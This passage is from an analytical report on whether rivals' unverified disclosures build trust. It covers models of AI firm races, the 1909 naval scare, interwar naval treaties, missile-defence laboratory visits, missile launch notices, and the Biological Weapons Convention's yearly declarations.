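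L* = −ln[0.8(1 − h)(2 + h)] ÷ (1.5 + h)

| Hazard | Value of cheating if the rival sees at once | Value if the rival never sees | Longest lag that sustains pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.476 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.435 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.339 | 0.408 | 0.87 |

At a hazard of 0.8 and a lag of 0.35, the cheating firm ends up with a lead of about 0.17 and earns almost a fifth more profit than it would if the firms raced with neither ahead, which is just enough to offset the danger of the race it started. If the hazard is below 0.5, pacing fails however short the lag. It holds at any lag once the hazard reaches 1, because even a race that the rival never noticed would be worth no more than 0.4.

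The units of time are arbitrary. If one unit stood for ten years, the discount rate would be 30 per cent a year, the hazards would be between 6 and 9.5 per cent a year, and the three lags would be about ten months, three and a half years and nearly nine years. These figures are not estimates for real companies. But firms can tolerate slower news when the danger is greater, because the race that would follow discovery is then a worse punishment. Firms that disagree about the danger may also disagree about how quickly they need to know, although the model does not cover this because both firms know the hazard.

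Rivals in this model observe true capability after a delay and never receive a report that might be false. The figures therefore measure the value of learning the truth sooner, not the value of promises. A firm that was secretly racing could publish reassuring reports throughout, and its rival would still learn the truth only at deployment. An unchecked report shortens the delay only if the firm has some other reason to make it accurate.

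Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, and suggest an embedded evaluator, an outside body that tracks research from inside the company. That would be verification, but unchecked statements might still help when the hazard is between 0.5 and 1, because racing and pacing are then both self-enforcing and firms must somehow settle on one. Joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag in the model, so even very fast news would not make firms pace.

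The assumption that internal models are harmless is also questionable. If a company's internal system could cause a disaster, racing in secret would endanger the company sooner, which might make it less tempting. But it would also expose the company's rival to a risk the rival could not see.

Players in simulated technology races seem to act before the technology is deployed. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) collects what three facilitators learned from 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as governments and AI companies. The facilitators reported that deception was common even when players had agreed to slow down, and that the theft of models or research secrets was among the most frequent events. Players running firms often stressed safety to governments while giving it low priority internally.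 This is weak evidence, because it rests on the facilitators' recollections and the players had nothing real to lose, but it suggests that firms would distrust reports and look for other ways to check them.

### Why faster news can delay a pause

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), written by the same economists a few months earlier, models firms that can stop but can't restart. A firm learns that its rival has stopped after a random delay. During the delay, the technology of the firm that stopped first stands still while its rival's improves, and the danger continues because the rival is still advancing. If the average delay is long enough, there is no good time to stop first, and there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster strikes. This could not happen under the same conditions if each firm learned immediately that the other had stopped.

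Faster detection does not always help, however. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that suspect each other of being a reckless type that never stops. If suspicion is strong, every equilibrium is a race to disaster, while if it is weak, two sensible firms are very unlikely to race for ever. At middling levels of suspicion, stopping immediately and racing for ever can both be equilibria, and a moderate improvement in detection may do harm. A firm that expects to learn quickly that its rival has stopped loses little by waiting for that news before stopping itself. If both firms reason this way, neither stops first. Immediate stopping becomes stable again only when detection is faster still.

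If a company promises to announce its own pause promptly, its competitors might be tempted in the same way to wait for the announcement before acting. The signals in the model are always true, but real announcements might be false, which would give competitors even more reason to wait.

### Giving away know-how

A disclosure can also help a rival do the research. Economists who study competition between firms treat this as a drawback that a firm weighs against the reward for announcing a discovery. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) models two firms working on a project with two stages, such as a new engine followed by the aircraft that uses it. Nobody knows at the start whether the first stage is possible. A firm that solves it can announce the solution and collect the full reward for that stage, provided the other firm has not secretly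 solved it too. The other firm can then use the solution to start on the second stage. A firm that keeps its solution secret can work on the second stage alone, but it risks having to share the first reward later.

In the only symmetric equilibrium, firms announce early successes, hide later ones and eventually give up if they have not succeeded. A firm hides a late success because its rival is close to quitting and an announcement would keep the rival in the race.

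Silence discourages rivals most while firms are still announcing their successes, because it then suggests that nobody has succeeded. Suppose each of two firms would take a year on average to solve the first stage if it were possible, and both start by putting the chance that it is possible at 50 per cent. After six months with no success of its own and no announcement from the other, each would put the chance at 27 per cent. If one then announced a success, its rival would learn how to solve the problem and would also be certain that it had a solution. Roussel and colleagues found that knowing a solution exists could itself encourage racing.

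The pattern depends on a reward for announcing, such as a patent. A state gains no patent income from revealing a weapons breakthrough, so it has less reason to disclose even an early one. Song and Zhao list several other motives that firms may have, drawn from earlier studies. An announcement can signal strength and commitment, or lead a cautious competitor to drop out. A firm may also publish an idea to establish prior art, a public record that prevents anyone else from patenting it. A disclosure made to frighten competitors away is not meant to build confidence, even if it ends a race.

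How much a leak matters depends partly on who receives it. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of risky technologies by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a laggard that is not very capable does not use such a technology unless it catches up with the leader. A published method that helps it catch up could therefore create a second source of danger. A broad statement of priorities is less likely to help a laggard catch up than a technical report, although even the name of a promising line of research can help a competitor avoid some false starts.

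Deliberately sharing know-how may sometimes slow a race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a bargain in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The bargain is self-enforcing because each side does better by keeping it. If the rewards of supremacy are high, though, it can prevent a race only when the gap between the two sides is neither too small nor too large. Because the laggard can use the discoveries it receives, it has less need to take the leader's word.

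### When proof of restraint exposes weakness

Governments also have a security reason to keep quiet. In 2020 the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued that arms control is rare because the information that would prove a state's restraint may also show an enemy where the state is vulnerable. An inspector who confirms that a laboratory contains no weapon also learns the laboratory's location and capabilities, and perhaps how to destroy it. If an agreement requires more openness than a state considers safe, the state will refuse, even if it intends to comply.

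In the assurance game of the previous section, a willing partner would give up at most 2 units of payoff to be believed, so it would refuse any proof that reduced its security by more than that.

Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented the American missile build-up by credibly sharing its capabilities. But an honest account would have revealed how few missiles it had, when it was using the appearance of strength to win concessions. They also cite 2008 research by Meirowitz and Sartori, which found that states prefer to keep their capabilities private to bargain better, even when this makes war more likely.

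Revealing strength can also be dangerous. In a model that Bas and Coe published in 2016, the estimated time until a state completes a new weapon predicts a preventive attack better than the fact that the state is arming. A progress report showing that a state is close to success could provoke the attack the state fears.

States may find unverified disclosure attractive because it reveals so little. A government can describe the purpose of a programme without giving its location, or declare that it will not test a weapon without showing how far the design has advanced. But its rival gets no proof that the statement is true. The government can reduce this problem by disclosing details that the rival can check from outside but that are of little use for planning an attack, such as the date of a test that satellites will see anyway. A promise not to pursue a line of research offers few details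 of this kind.

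## What happened when states announced what they planned to build or test?

Before the First World War, Germany set out its naval building plan in published Fleet Laws. Rivals could check much of such a plan from outside, because a battleship occupied a shipyard for about three years. British officials relied on the laws to predict German building until the autumn of 1908, when they found that Germany had departed from the timetable they set.

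### The naval scare of 1909

Germany's navy laws provided for a fleet of 38 battleships, 20 armoured cruisers, 38 small cruisers and 144 destroyers by 1920, according to Hansard (1910), the official record of debates in the British Parliament. The laws also fixed when Germany would start building its ships. Seligmann explains in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* that the British therefore expected Germany to have no more than 13 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912. Dreadnoughts were the new battleships and battle cruisers that had made older ones look obsolete.

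The Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, knew that the German arms firm Krupp was enlarging its gun works, but this did not greatly worry it while Germany kept to the building timetable set in German law. Reginald McKenna, the minister for the navy, told MPs that in the winter of 1907–8 the Admiralty had no indication that Germany meant to build ahead of that timetable (Hansard, 1909).

On 13 October 1908 a Berlin newspaper reported that the German navy had already assigned orders for two battleships that it was not due to order until April 1909. The British naval attaché confirmed the story. Trevor Dawson, an executive of the arms firm Vickers who gathered intelligence for the Admiralty, later saw from the ice in front of a Danzig shipyard that work had begun on the keel of a large battleship. The Admiralty inferred that ships begun early would also be finished early, and that Germany might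 bring others forward.

In January 1909, the British Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told Berlin what Britain had heard about German shipbuilding. German officials replied with a series of verbal statements, which Grey reported to the House of Commons on 29 March (Hansard, *Vote of Censure*). They said that Germany would not accelerate its programme and would not have 13 dreadnoughts until the end of 1912. They also said that Germany had promised the contracts for two ships early, but that neither ship would be ready for commission before October 1912. Grey stressed that this was a declaration of intention, which left Germany free to change its mind.

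The forecasts that circulated that spring differed widely. The Spectator (1909) gives those of Arthur Balfour, the Leader of the Opposition, and Seligmann gives the actual number.

| Source of the figure | German dreadnoughts | Date |
|---|---|---|
| German statement to Grey | Fewer than 13 | Until the end of 1912 |
| British calculation from the published timetable | 13 at most | Spring 1912 |
| Admiralty, after the early orders | 17, possibly 21 | Spring 1912 |
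| Balfour | 21, possibly 25 | July 1912 |
| Actual number | 10 | Spring 1912 |

Grey told MPs that he accepted the German statements in good faith, but the government still wanted the power to order four ships beyond the four already planned. He explained that Germany could stockpile gun turrets, which took longer to make than the hull, without breaking its word, and then build quickly if its intentions changed. Arthur Lee, speaking for the Opposition, objected that a declaration of intention "may become obsolete in a week", whereas a battleship took at least two years to build.

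In July the government decided to build the extra four dreadnoughts, making eight in all, up from two ordered the year before. According to a question to McKenna in Hansard (1911), the July decision meant Britain would have 20 dreadnoughts complete in 1912 instead of 16.

The main German assurance proved roughly right, since Germany had only 10 dreadnoughts in the spring of 1912. Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the German navy office, admitted to the Reichstag at the end of March 1909 that he had promised two contracts early, and said he had done so to get a better price. The two ships entered service in May and July 1912, ahead of the October date given to Grey but more than three years after the official contract date of 1 April 1909. The Admiralty had overlooked that German yards took 36 to 40 months to build a large ship, partly because the armour plate usually arrived late. If the previous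 attaché's later account is right, the Admiralty had also heard an innocent explanation in August 1908, when he told London that the yards wanted to keep their men employed during a slump.

Seligmann argues that the Admiralty's alarm was sincere, though some historians suspect that it played up the threat to win a bigger budget. If it did, the scare is weak evidence about whether anyone believed Germany. But McKenna had been a strict opponent of naval spending, and he risked his career by demanding eight ships. An internal navy publication was also still repeating the claim about early contracts in January 1913, after the scare had ended.

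The published timetable made Germany more predictable for as long as Germany kept to it. But when the British compared two early contracts with the timetable, the contracts looked like part of a secret plan. Tirpitz had always denied ordering ships ahead of schedule. Once he admitted it, the Admiralty no longer believed what he said about completion dates, and Admiral Fisher, the professional head of the navy, wrote that Britain needed "a large margin against lying".

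Britain also had far more to lose than Germany from misplaced trust. Grey told MPs that a superior German navy would threaten Britain's existence because Germany also had a large army, while no British fleet could threaten Germany's existence. In the assurance game described earlier, a state that held back while its rival raced got a payoff of 0, and it needed to be two-thirds sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. If that payoff were −20, the state would need to be about 96 per cent sure. A verbal statement that its makers could withdraw at any time was unlikely to produce that much confidence.

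The British found out about the early contracts within months, but they could not confirm the completion dates until 1912, when it would have been too late to start building ships in response. They therefore planned for what Germany could build. Winston Churchill, McKenna's successor, explained in Hansard (1912) that McKenna's warning about German building speed had concerned the potential rate, not the actual one.

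Grey suggested that the two Admiralties exchange figures on the progress of their shipbuilding through their naval attachés. He thought messages passed along a chain of foreign ministries and ambassadors would never remove the suspicion.

### What navies told each other in the 1930s

Britain, France and the United States later put a similar idea into practice in the Second London Naval Treaty, signed on 25 March 1936, though without Germany at first. Each agreed to send the others its building programme every year, and to wait four months after giving a ship's main particulars before laying the keel. The treaty also limited battleships to 35,000 tons. It was legally binding, but nobody could board a ship to check compliance.

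Japan had walked out of the conference that January and was not obliged to give the others any information. By early 1938 the others had heard persistent reports that Japan was building battleships above the limit. On 5 February they asked Japan to assure them that it was not. Japan refused a week later, arguing that exchanging information would do little for disarmament unless countries also limited the size of their fleets.

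The treaty had an "escalator clause", which released members from the limit if a non-member exceeded it. The three governments invoked the clause at the end of March, and in June they raised the limit to 45,000 tons. Japan had laid down the battleship Yamato, of about 64,000 tons, in November 1937.

The three governments were right to treat Japan's silence as a bad sign. But the theory of unravelling depends on rivals knowing how bad the worst case could be, and these governments didn't know. Their new limit was still 19,000 tons below the displacement of the ship Japan was already building. They had responded to a refusal to disclose by allowing themselves to build more, much as Britain had responded to a disclosure it doubted.

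Germany, by contrast, accepted the 35,000-ton limit and the exchange of notices in an agreement with Britain in July 1937. It declared the battleship Bismarck at 35,000 tons, but the true figure was about 41,700. The Admiralty broadly accepted the German figure before the war and learned the real one only after fighting had begun.

This lie lasted because it was about the ship's weight, which observers could not easily judge. Germany could hardly have hidden the ship itself, since a crowd watched Bismarck's launch in Hamburg in February 1939. Most of the other details in the notice were true, which probably made the false figure easier to accept. Meanwhile, Britain was building five battleships to a design based on the 35,000-ton limit. It might have built the same ships anyway, since it needed them quickly, but it chose the design with a mistaken idea of what they would face.

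### Missile-defence laboratories

Outsiders can observe less of a research programme than of a shipyard. In March 1983 President Reagan began what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to research ways to shoot down ballistic missiles, including from space. Soviet leaders feared that a working defence would allow the United States to strike first and block the retaliation. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted such defences, and the two sides disagreed about how much testing it permitted.

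Reagan offered the Soviet Union "open laboratories", meaning that experts from each country could visit the other's research sites. The Reagan Library's *Instructions for Eighth NST Negotiating Round*, written for the Nuclear and Space Talks that resumed in Geneva on 5 May 1987, told American negotiators to propose a wider "predictability package" of open laboratories, mutual observation of tests and perhaps a yearly exchange of data about each side's programmes. The Soviet side had said it worried that it could not predict the course of future research.

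The package was not meant to restrict American programmes further. It accompanied a proposal that both countries promise not to leave the ABM Treaty in order to deploy defences before the end of 1994, after which either could deploy them unless the two agreed otherwise. Moscow would have learned more about SDI, which it mainly wanted to limit. If the package had worked perfectly, it might have confirmed Soviet fears that the programme was making progress.

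#### What the visits corrected

The Soviet Union and the United States allowed some visits without waiting for an agreement. In July 1989 Soviet officials admitted a group of American scientists and members of Congress to a laser facility at Sary Shagan, a test range in Kazakhstan. The Pentagon had warned for years that lasers there might be able to damage satellites. The equipment the visitors saw was far too weak for that. In December Soviet specialists visited American SDI projects, including Alpha, a chemical laser in California. They probably had fewer misconceptions to correct, because Congress and the press had already discussed SDI at length.

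The Sary Shagan visit is good evidence about the lasers the Americans saw, but it could not rule out a stronger laser elsewhere and revealed little about what Soviet scientists planned to build next. Visits were more conclusive when the worry was about a particular structure. *Beyond Treaties* (Acton 2012) includes an account by Linton Brooks, a former chief US negotiator, of another set of exchanges that Washington proposed in June 1989. American experts visited Soviet submarine tunnels, and what they saw eased their government's concerns about the tunnels.

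A visit could also leave a dispute unresolved. In December 1987, American officials went to Gomel, in Soviet Belarus, to look at radars that Washington considered illegally deployed. The radars were not operational. According to the American instructions for a 1988 review of the ABM Treaty (*National Security Decision Directive 313*, in Foreign Relations of the United States), this made no difference because the United States objected to the radars being there at all.

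#### Why no agreement followed

One obstacle was a much larger radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Soviet Union claimed it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. The United States rejected the claim because of features it could observe from outside. The radar stood more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and pointed across Soviet territory towards a coast 4,600 kilometres away, and its angle suited it to watching the horizon for missiles. Under the 1988 instructions, American delegates were to say that no agreement on defence and space was possible while the radar existed.

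The Soviet foreign minister conceded in October 1989 that the radar violated the treaty. His government had already promised to dismantle it, so this obstacle was disappearing. In September the government had also stopped making START, a treaty to reduce long-range nuclear weapons, conditional on a settlement on missile defence. That made START easier to conclude but gave both sides less reason to compromise over defences. They signed START in July 1991, but still had no agreement on predictability measures when the Soviet Union dissolved that December.

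The more basic problem was that Washington wanted to keep its freedom to deploy defences and Moscow wanted to restrict it. Even accurate information about research could not settle that disagreement. Reagan's offer may have been sincere, but his sincerity was not what Soviet negotiators doubted most. The visits suggest that both governments could tolerate some openness.

States can declare missile defences more easily once the work has moved from research to hardware. In 2012 Steven Pifer, a former American ambassador, proposed in Acton's collection that the United States send Russia a yearly list of its interceptors, radars and launchers, with the maximum number planned for each of the next ten years. One type of interceptor took about two years to arrive after a decision to buy it, so the United States could promise Russia two years' notice of an increase. This would have been a more useful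 promise than the one Grey received in 1909, because the notice period matched the delivery time. The promise would not have covered a new kind of interceptor still being designed.

### Missile launches

The United States and the Soviet Union had more success with a much narrower disclosure. On 31 May 1988 they agreed to notify each other of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) sets out the terms. Each side gives at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, the launch area and the area where the missile will come down. The notice remains valid for four days, so a short delay requires no new message. The two governments exchange these notices through centres in Washington and Moscow, which they had agreed in 1987 to set up.

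Reagan had proposed advance notice of ballistic missile launches in 1982, but the Soviet Union refused to discuss confidence-building measures separately from a wider treaty. In mid-May 1988 the negotiators separated the launch notices from START, and the two countries signed an agreement by the end of the month. The 1987 predictability package, by contrast, was tied to the dispute over missile defence.

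Alberque and colleagues know of no reported disruption since the agreement took effect. The Russian government says it kept sending notices after 28 February 2023, when it stopped implementing New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear forces. Most information about compliance is confidential, but Alberque and colleagues infer that the notices have continued since New START expired on 5 February 2026, because neither side has accused the other of stopping. This inference is weaker evidence than a published record, but each country can detect the other's launches and would have a motive to complain about a missing notice.

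In 2024 Russia even told the United States that it was about to attack targets in Ukraine with an Oreshnik, a new ballistic missile.

An accurate notice can still fail if it does not reach the people watching the radar. In 1995 Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American missile fired from a submarine. Norway had announced the launch beforehand, but the notice had not reached the radar crews.

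#### Why wider schemes struggled

Attempts to extend the 1988 agreement show how much its simplicity helped. In June 2000 Russia and the United States agreed to create a centre in Moscow where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would share data from their early-warning systems around the clock. A second agreement that December would have required notices before and after launches of space rockets and many more missiles. Neither agreement came into operation. The governments quarrelled over funding, liability and tax, and Russia would not proceed while the United States and NATO continued to develop missile defences in Europe.

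The Hague Code of Conduct, a politically binding set of rules that many states adopted in 2002, also calls for notice of missile and space launches. Compliance has been patchy. Russia began sending notices in 2004 but suspended them in 2008, complaining that the United States had not complied. The United States began sending them in 2010. China has not joined the code and has resisted a formal notification agreement with the United States, citing operational security and the risk of helping foreign intelligence. It did notify the United States and other countries before testing a long-range missile over the Pacific in 2024, but it is not obliged to do so again.

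India and Pakistan have notified each other of ballistic missile tests under an October 2005 agreement. Each has complained that the other failed to announce tests it should have. The agreement does not cover cruise missiles, and in March 2022 India accidentally fired one that flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan. India did not use its hotlines to warn Pakistan and took 48 hours to acknowledge the accident. India could hardly have given advance notice of an accident, but the delay shows that a state that regularly announces planned tests may still be slow to disclose an unplanned launch.

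### How long a false statement can last

Satellites and radars would usually expose a false launch notice within minutes by showing a missile leaving from the wrong place or heading in the wrong direction. A notice with no launch would attract little attention, since tests are often delayed. Detection is fast enough that even governments that distrust each other can rely on the notification system.

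Germany gave a false figure for Bismarck's displacement that went undetected for years, allowing it to build a heavier ship than Britain expected. A secret research programme could stay hidden as long and give rivals less warning, because they would have no ship to photograph. In 1909, by contrast, Germany's main assurance was roughly right, but Britain could not confirm this in time to use the information.

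A research programme becomes easier to check when it reaches a test that others can observe, but announcing the test reveals only part of the plan. A state could correctly announce every missile launch for ten years without disclosing what warhead it was designing, or whether it had abandoned a more ambitious missile before any launch.

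## What have uninspected declarations of biological research shown?

A scientist developing a vaccine and a scientist developing a weapon may grow the same bacteria in the same equipment, so a germ laboratory is even harder to judge from outside than a missile programme. Governments banned biological weapons in 1972 without agreeing how to inspect such laboratories. Since 1987 they have exchanged yearly declarations about their research, which no international body checks. This is the longest trial of declaring research without verification. Both Cold War superpowers left important work out of their declarations.

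### A ban that depends on purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 and has 189 member states, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). Members may never develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons. They must destroy any they have or divert them to peaceful purposes, and must not help anyone else acquire them. A member that suspects a breach can consult the other state or ask the UN Security Council to investigate, although any of its five permanent members can veto an investigation.

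The treaty that bans chemical weapons has an international organisation with its own inspectors to carry it out. The biological convention has only the support unit, an office in Geneva that member states agreed in 2022 to enlarge from three staff to four.

Under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), whether an activity is legal depends largely on its purpose. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by Richard Guthrie, explains the "general purpose criterion", under which anything relevant to the convention is forbidden unless a state holds it for a permitted purpose, and in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The ban therefore covers even undiscovered germs. But an outsider could have a full list of a laboratory's contents and still not know whether it was breaking the law.

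### What states declare

In 1986 the members agreed to exchange information every year to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions", and they sent the first returns in 1987. They added questions about defence programmes and past weapons programmes in 1991. They last changed the forms in 2011, when they dropped Form D, which covered contacts between scientists.

| Form | What a state reports |
|---|---|
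| A, part 1 | Research centres and laboratories, especially those with the highest level of containment |
| A, part 2 | Programmes of defence against biological weapons |
| B | Unusual outbreaks of disease |
| C | Publication of research |
| E | Laws and regulations |
| F | Past offensive and defensive research programmes |
| G | Vaccine factories |

Part 2 of Form A comes closest to a disclosure of military research. A state with a defence programme reports the programme's objectives, main areas of research and funding, including the share that goes to contractors. For each main site, it adds the location, the laboratory floor area, the number and professions of the staff, the kinds of germs and toxins studied, and any outdoor experiments with aerosols (fine airborne particles).

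Form F covers the period since 1 January 1946. A state that had an offensive programme gives the programme's dates and summarises the work, including any production, testing, stockpiling and destruction of weapons.

Each return covers the previous calendar year and is due by 15 April, so a project that begins in January may not appear for 15 months. A cover sheet lets a state tick "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare", and nobody is responsible for checking whether that is true.

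Participation has grown. Before 2021, no more than half the members took part in any year (Shearer, Potter and colleagues, *BWC confidence-building measures*, 2024). *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (CBW Events, 2025) lists 106 returns for 2023, 113 for 2024 and 101 received by mid-August 2025. The support unit had 108 by 12 September 2025 and thought the year would probably set a record.

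A missing return is weak evidence of a state's intentions. In August 2025, Bhutan told other members that small states mainly lacked resources, not political will, and several delegations agreed, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025). An official filling in the forms for the first time has to find out which ministries, universities and companies do relevant work, and may have several other treaties to report on. States have so many innocent reasons for not filing that unravelling, in which everyone discloses because silence looks suspicious, doesn't occur.

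In any case, the two best-known failures of the system involved states that did send returns.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union, which sponsored the convention with Britain and the United States, declared in 1975 that it possessed no biological weapons. By then it had set up Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly made medicines and vaccines but whose main work was developing weapons. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, estimated in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that more than 60,000 people worked in the whole weapons programme at its peak in the late 1980s. They studied plague, anthrax and smallpox, among other diseases, and tried to breed bacteria that antibiotics could not kill.

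In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. When the United States asked for an explanation the following year, Soviet officials said that people had eaten infected meat. Some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found this plausible. Meselson later took a team to the city to investigate, and in 1994 they published a map of the victims. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip that began at a military laboratory and followed the wind direction of one day in early April. Farm animals had died farther along the same line.

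The Soviet Union submitted declarations from the first round in 1987. They described laboratories doing permitted work and left out its weapons programme. Until 1991 the forms had no questions about defence programmes or past offensive work, so Soviet officials could conceal the programme mainly by omission.

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, gave the first detailed account of the Soviet programme after defecting to Britain in October 1989 during a trip to Paris. The programme he described was far larger than Western intelligence agencies had believed. The British and American governments confronted Soviet leaders in 1990, and in January 1991 a joint team visited four Biopreparat sites.

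The visitors saw chambers for testing aerosols that they found hard to explain as vaccine research, though the hosts insisted that all the work was defensive. At Vector, an institute in Siberia, a scientist mentioned work on the smallpox virus, which only two laboratories, neither of them Vector, had permission to keep. Unlike the visit to the Sary Shagan lasers, these visits strengthened Western suspicions, but they did not make the hosts admit to offensive work.

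Soviet experts visited four American sites in return in December 1991. Alibek, one of them, had believed that the United States also kept a secret programme, but he concluded from what he saw that it had given up its weapons long before. President Nixon had announced this in 1969. His statement was true, but many Soviet officials had not believed it and had treated the supposed American programme as a reason to continue their own.

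Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged early in 1992 that his country had been slow to carry out the convention. In April he banned offensive work by decree, and in May he told a Russian newspaper that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. In its Form F that year, Russia dated the offensive programme from 1946 to March 1992, which means it continued for 17 years after the convention came into force.

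The United States and Britain thought even this declaration incomplete, and in September 1992 they agreed with Russia on further visits. The arrangement broke down within a few years over access to military sites, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories. Since 2021 the US State Department has formally assessed that Russia has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

The declarations contributed very little to this. Western governments learned of the programme from a defector, obtained more evidence by visiting, and received the Russian Form F only after Yeltsin had begun to admit the truth. Detection was also very slow, as Pasechnik defected 14 years after the convention came into force. In the repeated game described earlier, a racer that expected to go unnoticed for 14 years would keep its promise only if it valued each year's payoff at least 92 per cent as much as the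 previous year's.

The Soviet Union also suffered little from the eventual exposure. Its rivals mostly dealt with the matter in private, at a time when they wanted Gorbachev, and then Yeltsin, to succeed.

### American projects that stayed off the forms

On 4 September 2001 the *New York Times* reporters Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad revealed three secret American projects:

- In a project called Clear Vision, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) built and tested a model of a Soviet bomblet for spreading germs, to see how well it would work.
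- In Project Bacchus, a Pentagon agency bought ordinary commercial equipment and assembled a small germ factory in Nevada, to find out whether terrorists could do the same without attracting attention. It produced only harmless bacteria.
- In Project Jefferson, the Pentagon's intelligence agency planned to recreate a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had altered, to find out whether it could defeat the American vaccine.

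The United States had regularly sent returns describing a large defence programme, but they omitted these projects. Officials maintained that the work was defensive and therefore legal. That is a reasonable position on the germs, since the convention lets states keep them for protective purposes. The legality of the CIA's model bomblet was more doubtful, because the convention also bans equipment designed to deliver germs for hostile purposes and makes no exception for building such equipment to study it. Officials in the Clinton administration had disagreed about whether the model was legal.

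The American omissions are less serious than the Soviet ones. No evidence has emerged that the United States meant to use the results to make weapons, and the three projects were tiny compared with Biopreparat. But a foreign analyst who found the bomblet without knowing its purpose might easily have taken it for part of a weapons programme. The United States had described its defence programme every year without mentioning the projects, so they invited the same suspicion as Germany's early battleship contracts in 1908.

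The United States had a motive for secrecy that an honest state could share, because a list of the attacks a country is studying may show an enemy which ones it can't yet stop. If it had described the projects in general terms, it would probably have caused less alarm in 2001, though nobody could have confirmed their purpose from the description.

In the 1990s the convention's members began negotiating a legally binding protocol to strengthen it, and the draft provided for declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would put defence and commercial secrets at risk. According to the *New York Times*, officials said that the need to keep projects like these secret was a significant reason for the rejection. CBW Events observes that a number of delegates wanted the talks to continue, and that they could have if consensus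 had not been required. The yearly declarations remained the members' main formal means of learning about each other's work.

### What the users of the system think of it

Between May 2023 and January 2024, Shearer's team at Johns Hopkins University held 37 interviews to find out why the declarations had not done more. They spoke to 53 people from 24 countries, of whom 38 were from national delegations and 15 were independent experts. The team sorted what people said into 73 categories and looked for the subjects that came up most often.

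The interviews are good evidence of how the system works in practice, but weaker evidence of whether the declarations are true. Seventeen of the 23 delegation interviews were with countries that regularly submit declarations, so the study provides less evidence about countries that don't. The published list of interviewees includes nobody from Russia, China or Iran.

Shearer and colleagues conclude that the declarations have made no meaningful difference to confidence in compliance. Their interviewees gave several reasons:

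- They expected states to leave out anything incriminating, and to report little that other governments could not find elsewhere.
- States sometimes interpret the questions differently, for instance over which work counts as defence, and an official may simply make a mistake. With no procedure for following up, other states may be unable to tell an error from a lie.
- The forms reflect the biology of the 1980s. Researchers can now do important work in small laboratories below the highest level of containment, so floor area and staff numbers reveal less than they once did.
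- Few governments have time to study the returns. The support unit reports how many arrive but has neither the staff nor the authority to analyse what is in them.

Language is another obstacle, because states may submit declarations in any of the six official UN languages. One interviewee recalled an estimate that translating everything by hand would cost about $1 million a year, nearly half the convention's annual budget. An online platform introduced in 2024 offers automatic translation, but only for public declarations.

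Most of the returns that governments submit under the Biological Weapons Convention are not public. Shearer and colleagues counted 104 returns for 2023, excluding duplicates, and outside researchers could read only 31 of them. Every member government can read all of them, so restricting public access doesn't hide anything from a rival that belongs to the convention. It mainly keeps out the academics and campaigners who might have time to analyse the returns. Some interviewees thought that certain governments had restricted their returns years ago and never reconsidered, or didn't know that the returns were restricted.

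These weaknesses reinforce one another, because a ministry has little reason to put effort into a declaration it doubts anyone reads, and other states have little reason to read one that lacks detail.

Shearer and colleagues suggest ways to reverse this. Experienced states could help newcomers with their first return, which takes the most work. This might have a lasting effect, since 88 of the 128 states that first took part in 2020 or earlier sent returns in at least half of the years that followed. States could also start with a single form, as Japan has proposed, or publish most of a return while restricting the sensitive parts. They would also like a central body to summarise the returns each year and note changes, and an informal setting where states could ask each other questions without accusing anyone.

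These measures would do more to reduce neglect than deception. Help with filling in forms would not stop a government from hiding a weapons programme. Central analysis might make hiding one harder, because analysts could compare the government's declarations with scientific papers, company records and its earlier declarations.

### What the declarations can still do

CBW Events reports broad agreement that the declarations lack the detail needed to judge whether a state is complying. Defenders of the system do not claim that it detects violations, but they argue that the declarations do two more modest things.

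Declarations can give other governments a baseline. If a state has described its defence laboratories every year, others can ask why one has doubled its staff, or why satellite images show a building that the declaration doesn't mention. This is a reasonable argument, but it depends on somebody reading the declarations and asking. Few of the delegations in the Johns Hopkins study reported following up with another state. Interviewees also stressed that governments have to combine declarations with other evidence, and in the Soviet case governments relied almost entirely on that other evidence.

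The other benefit is better oversight at home. Officials from numerous delegations told Shearer and colleagues that collecting the information had taught them about their own country's laboratories, revealed gaps in its laws, and put them in touch with officials and laboratories they needed to know. This claim rests on the officials' own word, but they were describing direct experience and had no obvious reason to invent it. The benefit doesn't depend on rivals believing the declaration. It may also help other countries indirectly, because a government that knows what its laboratories are doing is better able to prevent an accident or stop a rogue scientist.

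It helps least where suspicion is greatest. The Soviet leadership did not need a form to learn that it had a weapons programme.

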